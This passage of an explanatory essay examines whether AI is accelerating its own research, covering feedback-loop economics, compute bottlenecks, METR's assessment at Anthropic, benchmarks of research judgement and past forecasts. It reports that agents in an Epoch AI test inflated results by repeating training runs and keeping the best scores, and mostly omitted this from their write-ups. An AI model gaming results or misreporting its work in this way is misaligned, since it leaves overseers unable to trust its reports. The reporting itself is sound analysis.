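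A loop this strong would still make a big difference. At 9 per cent per point, each 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. Progress would be about two and a half times as fast as the outside inputs alone could make it, but it would still depend on companies adding more people and compute.

Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a September guest post on Noahpinion, he uses the economists' model and estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On that estimate, a 1 per cent improvement would lead to only a further 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

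The gap between his estimate and the economists' figure depends largely on how much AI helps researchers. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means that each point raises research productivity by 1.5 to 3 per cent. Over 16 points, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. This lower range is quite plausible, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

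Another method in the economists' paper can give the same range. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computing suggests that one extra point of ability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of a company's research spending, the extra point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to the company's total research effort, which is 5 to 10 times below the threshold.

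But nobody outside the companies knows that share of spending, and it is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If AI researchers accounted for half of all research spending, each point would add 7.5 to 15 per cent, and the top of that range would reach the threshold. Naam's estimate may be a fair description of the loop today but out of date within a year or two.

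The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the doubling ratio is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. The gain of 9 per cent would then be enough, although Naam's range would still be too low.

Naam accepts that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He expects that progress to remain extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the post, calls himself agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe their calculation as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

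Their paper gives both sides good reason for caution. The help researchers get from each improvement in AI has been growing. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for research productivity, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more. Naam therefore has good grounds for saying that the loop does not yet sustain itself. His estimate is much weaker evidence about what will happen if AI takes over most of the research.

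### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

All the calculations so far assume that AI researchers would be useful even without more compute for their experiments. But AI research uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on the final training of released models, and nearly all the rest went on experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, it can't do so at all. For example, a taxi company with ten cars can have only ten taxis on the road, even if it has a thousand drivers. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve, while above 1 there is no such limit.

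The table shows how much research a company would get done with many more researchers but no extra compute, assuming that researchers and compute are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times as many researchers | With 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
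| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A larger shift would suggest that compute can more easily do the work of researchers.

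They got two very different answers. In their basic model the elasticity was about 2.6, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. In the other model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and the elasticity was about zero. The companies had far more compute by 2024, but each experiment also needed far more, so the number of experiments they could run had not grown nearly as much.

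With the high elasticity, a runaway requires only that λ is larger than β, as before. With the low elasticity, extra researchers soon have nothing to work with, so a runaway would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Bloom and his colleagues found the opposite in other industries.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design them to reveal more, and test an idea with little computing power before trying it on a large model. More efficient software also lets the same computers run more experiments of a given size. But some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test their ideas at full size.

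Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. If many improvements help only in larger runs, a company with a fixed amount of compute might find better algorithms and be unable to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept buying more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones.

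An elasticity below 1 could still allow a huge acceleration. On the assumptions in the table, the gain from extra researchers is limited to a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, but the limit rises to 16 at 0.8 and about 500 at 0.9. A real shortage of compute might therefore stop a runaway only after AI research had become many times faster than it is now.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out more by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. AI agents could supply the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

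### Why fast coding gives a smaller gain

Possible bottlenecks include a shortage of compute and work that AI cannot yet do well. In a 2026 analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa examined how a task that stays slow caps the gain from faster coding.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that took 20 days now takes 11, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, the project still takes ten days. If she uses some of the saved time to write many extra programs, her output of code could rise tenfold while her research goes less than twice as fast. Clark's report that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code is therefore weak evidence about how much their research has sped up.

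The same limit applies to the parts of an AI system. If half the cost of training comes from a step that AI can't improve, making every other step free only halves the total cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already runs calculations at half a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", with rapid gains in the parts AI is good at improving until another part holds the system back.

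The spurts may be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Algorithms could then improve ever faster while AI made much slower progress in medicine or business. But improvements in one area can help others. A system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

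A cap lasts only while the slow task stays slow. In the example, if AI also learns to do the other half of the researcher's work ten times faster, the project takes two days. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether AI will do so depends especially on research taste.

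### Loops that bring in more compute

The supply of compute can grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software feedback loop from two others that would increase this supply, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Money can also create a feedback loop, since a company with better models can earn or raise more to spend on chips and data.

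These loops add together, so growth can become explosive even if the software loop is too weak to cause this by itself. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a vertical asymptote within six years. The result depends on how strongly each loop feeds the others, which nobody has measured well. Ord's objection to continuous models also applies. A better algorithm can be in use within weeks, but a better chip must be designed, tested and manufactured before it can help with the next one.

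The money loop is already working. Revenue, and investors hoping for future returns, have paid for an expansion in which the world's computing capacity for AI has doubled about every seven months. But the expansion also needs electricity, land and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition.

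## What has been measured inside AI companies

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends largely on how much AI speeds up the people who build it. For years, outsiders had little evidence except staff surveys and counts of code. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let an outside group study its internal records, and OpenAI and Google published their own measurements. The results differ a good deal, partly because the companies measured different things.

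### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

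METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
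| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

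METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The months before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

The unreleased models helped METR see the change of pace, and the newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The newer internal models make that harder to believe.

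METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The 80 per cent share is a subjective judgement. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

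Readers can't check most of the evidence behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding.

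METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it kept control of its own methods. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic had reached a similar figure privately. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low,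 but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Google's steady pace

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. Its second is that AI has automated some parts of the work but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

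At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By recursive self-improvement, he meant AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

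Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so its progress would look steady even though AI was doing a lot. Things may also have changed between the October report and the interview. But the interview remark is weak evidence of a speed-up because it came without figures, while the October finding rests on measurements.

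Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not, perhaps because it used AI better or started from a slower period. The two companies' indexes also differ, and Google measured itself, whereas METR chose its own methods. With only two companies to compare, nobody can yet say which is typical.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Companies and their staff have put several numbers on AI's contribution, and they can easily seem to contradict each other.

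| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Code that Anthropic's staff merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| 12 times | Average speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls in October 2026 |
| 3.1 | Days of AI agents' work for each day of human work at OpenAI |
| About 2 times | Pace at which Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks |

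The share of code that AI writes is the least informative of these measures. If an engineer spends a morning diagnosing a bug and then asks an AI for a ten-line fix, AI has written all of the code, but the engineer did most of the work of solving the problem. Google's figures show that AI writes most of its code, but a person is involved in about seven out of eight changes.

The amount of code written is not a much better measure. AI may write longer programs than a person would, and it makes some work worth doing that people would have skipped before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But people presumably skipped the least promising experiments first, so the extra ones should yield fewer discoveries each.

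The amount of code is still some evidence. Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. That condition is hard to check, and others at METR disagree with him.

Staff estimates measure how fast people feel they are working. Anthropic's October polls had employees vote with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a twelvefold gain in the work that AI speeds up could mean only a twofold gain for the company. This would happen if that work used to take about 55 per cent of a project's time, because the other 45 per cent would take as long as before. For example, an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

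More formal surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the answers were weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poorly calibrated about such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". When the company later reported that staff felt four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it.

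OpenAI measures activity in more detail than its rivals and is careful about what it concludes from it. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. It also says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

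Sales figures can mislead in another way. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Throughout that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth accelerated because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

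### Trials with experienced programmers

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it compares the same people's work with and without AI. In METR's trial of early 2025, programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, but it slowed them down. They were working on large open-source projects they already knew well, which may have limited how much AI could help.

METR began a second trial later that year with newer tools and reported on the data in February (METR, 2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits needed about 4 per cent less time. In both groups, the margin of error was wide enough that AI may have had no effect.

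METR thought these figures were probably too low, because the trial had become hard to run. Some programmers would not take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, which were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. A trial like this needs people who will accept being randomly assigned to work without AI, and such people are harder to find as the tools get better.

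No later trial has been as good as the first. Even a good trial of programmers would not show how fast AI research is going, because much of that research consists of deciding which programs to write.

### Whether AI chooses good experiments

Several groups tested that kind of decision in 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test depended more on the choice of experiments than on programming skill. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

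This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, a model from nine months earlier would have been less than a third as efficient as the best human attempt. The result bears directly on the shortage of compute, because a researcher who learns as much from 43 units of compute as others learn from 100 has in effect more than twice the supply. It is not yet known whether this holds for experiments on the scale of a new model, where each attempt is expensive and researchers have few chances to learn from a mistake.

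AI agents at Anthropic have also done well at research with a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified these failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. AlphaEvolve and Hillis's sorting networks improved in the same way.

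AI agents did much less well in a test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave them a whole research project, based on a recent paper that had introduced a better way of training a model on its own mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as the human researchers' technique had. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

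Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human invention's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains made by breaking the rules. Even that smaller gain seemed to come from copying older methods.

When they could not make progress, both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten identical runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical run, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

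A lack of ideas was only part of the agents' difficulty. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. The test covers one invention, so it can't show how often agents would fail elsewhere. But it included steps that *TasteVal* had left to a separate coding agent, and the temptation to report success.

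### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

Research also involves judging ideas before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model had to pick the better proposal in each pair, and the researchers compared its choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people.

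Sixty per cent is not much better than guessing. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would do that well about one time in 25, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. These were much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

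One weakness of the test is that it measures agreement with experts, not which proposals would work. Experts themselves match the labels only about three times in four, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. But a very good judge should still agree with experts more often than chance, so the low scores probably reflect a real lack of judgement.

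METR found a similar gap later in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results.

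The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards correct answers, works best where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

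### Whether people are now the bottleneck

Sceptics cite the claim that human judgement limits AI research as a reason to doubt that research will speed up much, while optimists take it as a sign that only one obstacle is left. The tests support a narrower version of the claim. When an experiment soon produces a score, the best models already choose as well as good human researchers, or better. People are still better at deciding what is worth measuring and at judging a proposal before anyone has tried it.

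OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. These decisions may take up a small part of the working day, but they determine whether the rest of the work is useful.

The agents are limited by more than poor judgement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November follow-up, agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on inference, the running of trained models. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

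The agents tend to overstate their results, which makes human attention even scarcer. If a thousand agents each report a discovery and most of the reports are misleading, somebody has to find the real ones. The Riemann proof didn't have this problem because a computer could check it. The researchers had to check the claims from Owen and Bye's agents one by one, so more agents of that kind would have meant more checking.

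This gives some support to people who want to raise human intelligence first, because smarter researchers would have plenty to do. But as Benson-Tilsen feared, they would also speed up AI research by relieving the shortage that now slows it. They would have to arrive soon to make much difference. On the trend in *TasteVal*, models overtook the best human attempts at one kind of research judgement within a year, and a child conceived in 2027 will not be doing research until the 2040s at the earliest. Scores on *TASTE* show no such trend, so human judgement about which ideas are worth testing could remain valuable for much longer.

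### What a doubled pace means for a runaway

If METR is right, recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is already happening at Anthropic and is speeding up research there. That would rule out the strongest sceptical position, that AI's help is too slight to notice, but it would not show that the process is running away.

Suppose first that the doubling comes from a one-time gain in productivity, such as the arrival of good coding agents. Ideas still keep getting harder to find. In Jones's equation with β at 0.5, each doubling of the software cuts the growth from the same research effort to 71 per cent of its previous rate. After two doublings of the software, growth would be back to its old rate unless the company added more researchers or AI became still more helpful.

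Suppose instead that the speed-up comes from a steady loop, in which each improvement in AI leads to a further, smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues' model then gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If AI progresses 1.8 times as fast as it otherwise would, each 1 per cent improvement leads to about another 0.44 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80 per cent share for AI, those paces imply a further improvement of between about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. A loop sustains itself only when that number reaches 1 per cent, so even the high figure falls short. Most of this range lies above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

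By the same arithmetic, a loop speeds up progress much more as it approaches the threshold. If each 1 per cent improvement led to a further 0.5 per cent, progress would be twice as fast as without the loop. At 0.75 per cent it would be four times as fast, and at 0.9 per cent ten times. Seemingly small gains in how much each model helped a company's researchers could therefore turn a modest speed-up into a very large one.

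METR's data cover only one year after the change, which is too short to distinguish these cases. On the capability index, a straight line twice as steep as before means faster exponential growth, whereas in a runaway the line would keep getting steeper. If the pace fell back over the next year or two, that would suggest a one-time gain. If it settled at about twice the old rate, that would fit a loop below the threshold. If it rose to four and then eight times the old rate, without a matching increase in staff or compute, the loop would be close to sustaining itself or already past that point.

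All of these figures also concern well-specified tasks, where AI is improving fastest and tests are easiest to write. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks in its index, so the index will become less informative as the question becomes more urgent. Researchers have had the most difficulty measuring the abilities on which further acceleration may depend, such as knowing which problem to work on.

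## What each side predicted and how it turned out

People on both sides have named dates or described abilities that others could check, and many of these forecasts can now be compared with events. Other predictions are hard to prove wrong. Hillis expected the great change within his readers' lifetimes, which leaves decades for it to happen, and many sceptics have said only that it won't happen soon.

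### The early believers

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later another founder, Marvin Minsky, predicted that researchers would solve most of the problem of creating AI within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists both failures along with Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The list shows that leading scientists could be off by decades, but it can't show how often believers are wrong, because it leaves out every forecast that came true.

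In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second and projected that computers would match it by 2010. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in 2002. But his prediction of humanlike abilities by about 2010 failed, because nobody then knew how to produce them with that hardware.

Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by 2030 in IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* (2008), and that date is still four years away. He also predicted in the 1993 essay that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. This forecast is quoted less often, and its deadline passed in 2023 without any clear sign that people had those means.

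Kurzweil's two predictions are also still unresolved. In Worth's *the evolution revolution*, he predicts that by 2029 computers will understand language as well as people do, well enough to pass a properly run Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. He predicts the singularity for 2045.

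In June 2017, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 was at the early end of expert opinion. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) collected forecasts from Kurzweil, Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, which ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", according to Crowder (2017). That same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hassabis's current estimate for AGI is only about a year later than Kurzweil's.

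### The sceptics of 2008

IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report also includes short replies from well-known scientists and technologists. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, thought it unlikely "at least for a long time". The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in one, and compared it to the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood. T.J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, compared it to extraterrestrial life. He thought people would have seen extraterrestrial life by now if it existed, but that reasoning is odd when applied to a singularity, which is supposed to happen in the future.

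None of these forecasts has failed. Hofstadter's has more than 180 years to run, and Pinker and Rodgers gave no date. The sceptics did worse on particular abilities. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking for a concise description of it. They wrote that no program came close to doing this, and called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Ordinary chatbots now routinely produce such descriptions.

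Brooks said a true AGI would need a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought achieving all four might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, AI has the language ability, but robots still lack the dexterity. Moore had also said machines would struggle to match human fingers. Brooks strongly suspected that AGI would not arrive before 2030, which may yet prove correct.

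He was also confident that people would merge with their machines before any separate superhuman intelligence appeared, and so would always stay ahead of it. But since 2008, AI has improved far more than brain implants or any other method of raising human intelligence.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company behind the PalmPilot, gave the reply that has held up best, and nothing since then has contradicted it. He said that runaway growth in intelligence would never happen, because exponential growth always runs into resource limits. But he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly.

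In a 2023 interview on the *Game Thinking* podcast, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. He changed his mind more because he had watched language models do things he had expected to take centuries than because he had found a flaw in his old reasoning. He had been wrong about machines before. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game, but in 1997 a machine that did nothing but play chess beat the world champion.

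### The mathematical olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had been arguing about nearly the same question.

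| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3 per cent |
| Subject experts in the tournament | 8.6 per cent |
| Christiano | 8 per cent |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16 per cent |

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. The superforecasters' predictions were the least accurate, but even Yudkowsky, who has warned about an intelligence explosion for decades, had put the chance of a gold below 50%.

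*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September.

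The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, less than two years after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

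Most cautious forecasters, though, expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### What researchers think of the runaway argument

Researchers have also answered survey questions about the explosion itself. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Some were asked to assess the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of this group, according to the results released in 2017, 12 per cent thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely.

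AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, the second time in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Each time, slightly over half gave the argument at least an even chance of being right, compared with half in 2016. But between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it evidently changed many researchers' minds about when such machines would arrive but hardly any about whether runaway progress would follow.

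Their answers can't settle the matter, since knowing how to train a network doesn't make someone an authority on the returns to research. The question is also broader than Good's, because it concerns all technology. It doesn't specify when AI would take over research, so someone could call the argument quite likely and still expect nothing to happen this century.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has made some of the most detailed forecasts on the believers' side. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that correctly predicted widely used chatbots, models that work through problems step by step in text, and American limits on chip exports to China. He did not expect AI to play the board game Diplomacy at expert level until 2025, but by 2022 a program from Meta was outscoring most human players in an online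 league. He was too pessimistic about propaganda, predicting that the internet would split into territories under rival AI censors, which has not happened.

He had meant to continue the story up to AGI, but he stopped at 2026. The story ends before any intelligence explosion, so its good record doesn't cover the part that sceptics dispute most.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a central estimate, but Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely single year and that their median estimates were for later years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, had already described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimates both earlier and later.

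| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that could replace a leading company's programmers | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that could replace its human researchers | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The delay in the forecast got more attention than the return to earlier dates. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that a new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. That correction was reasonable at the time, but events surprised the team on this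 same point within a year.

The scenario's other numbers have held up fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. They were grading their own predictions, but others can check their figures. Revenue exceeded the scenario's prediction that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

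### The revisions of November 2026

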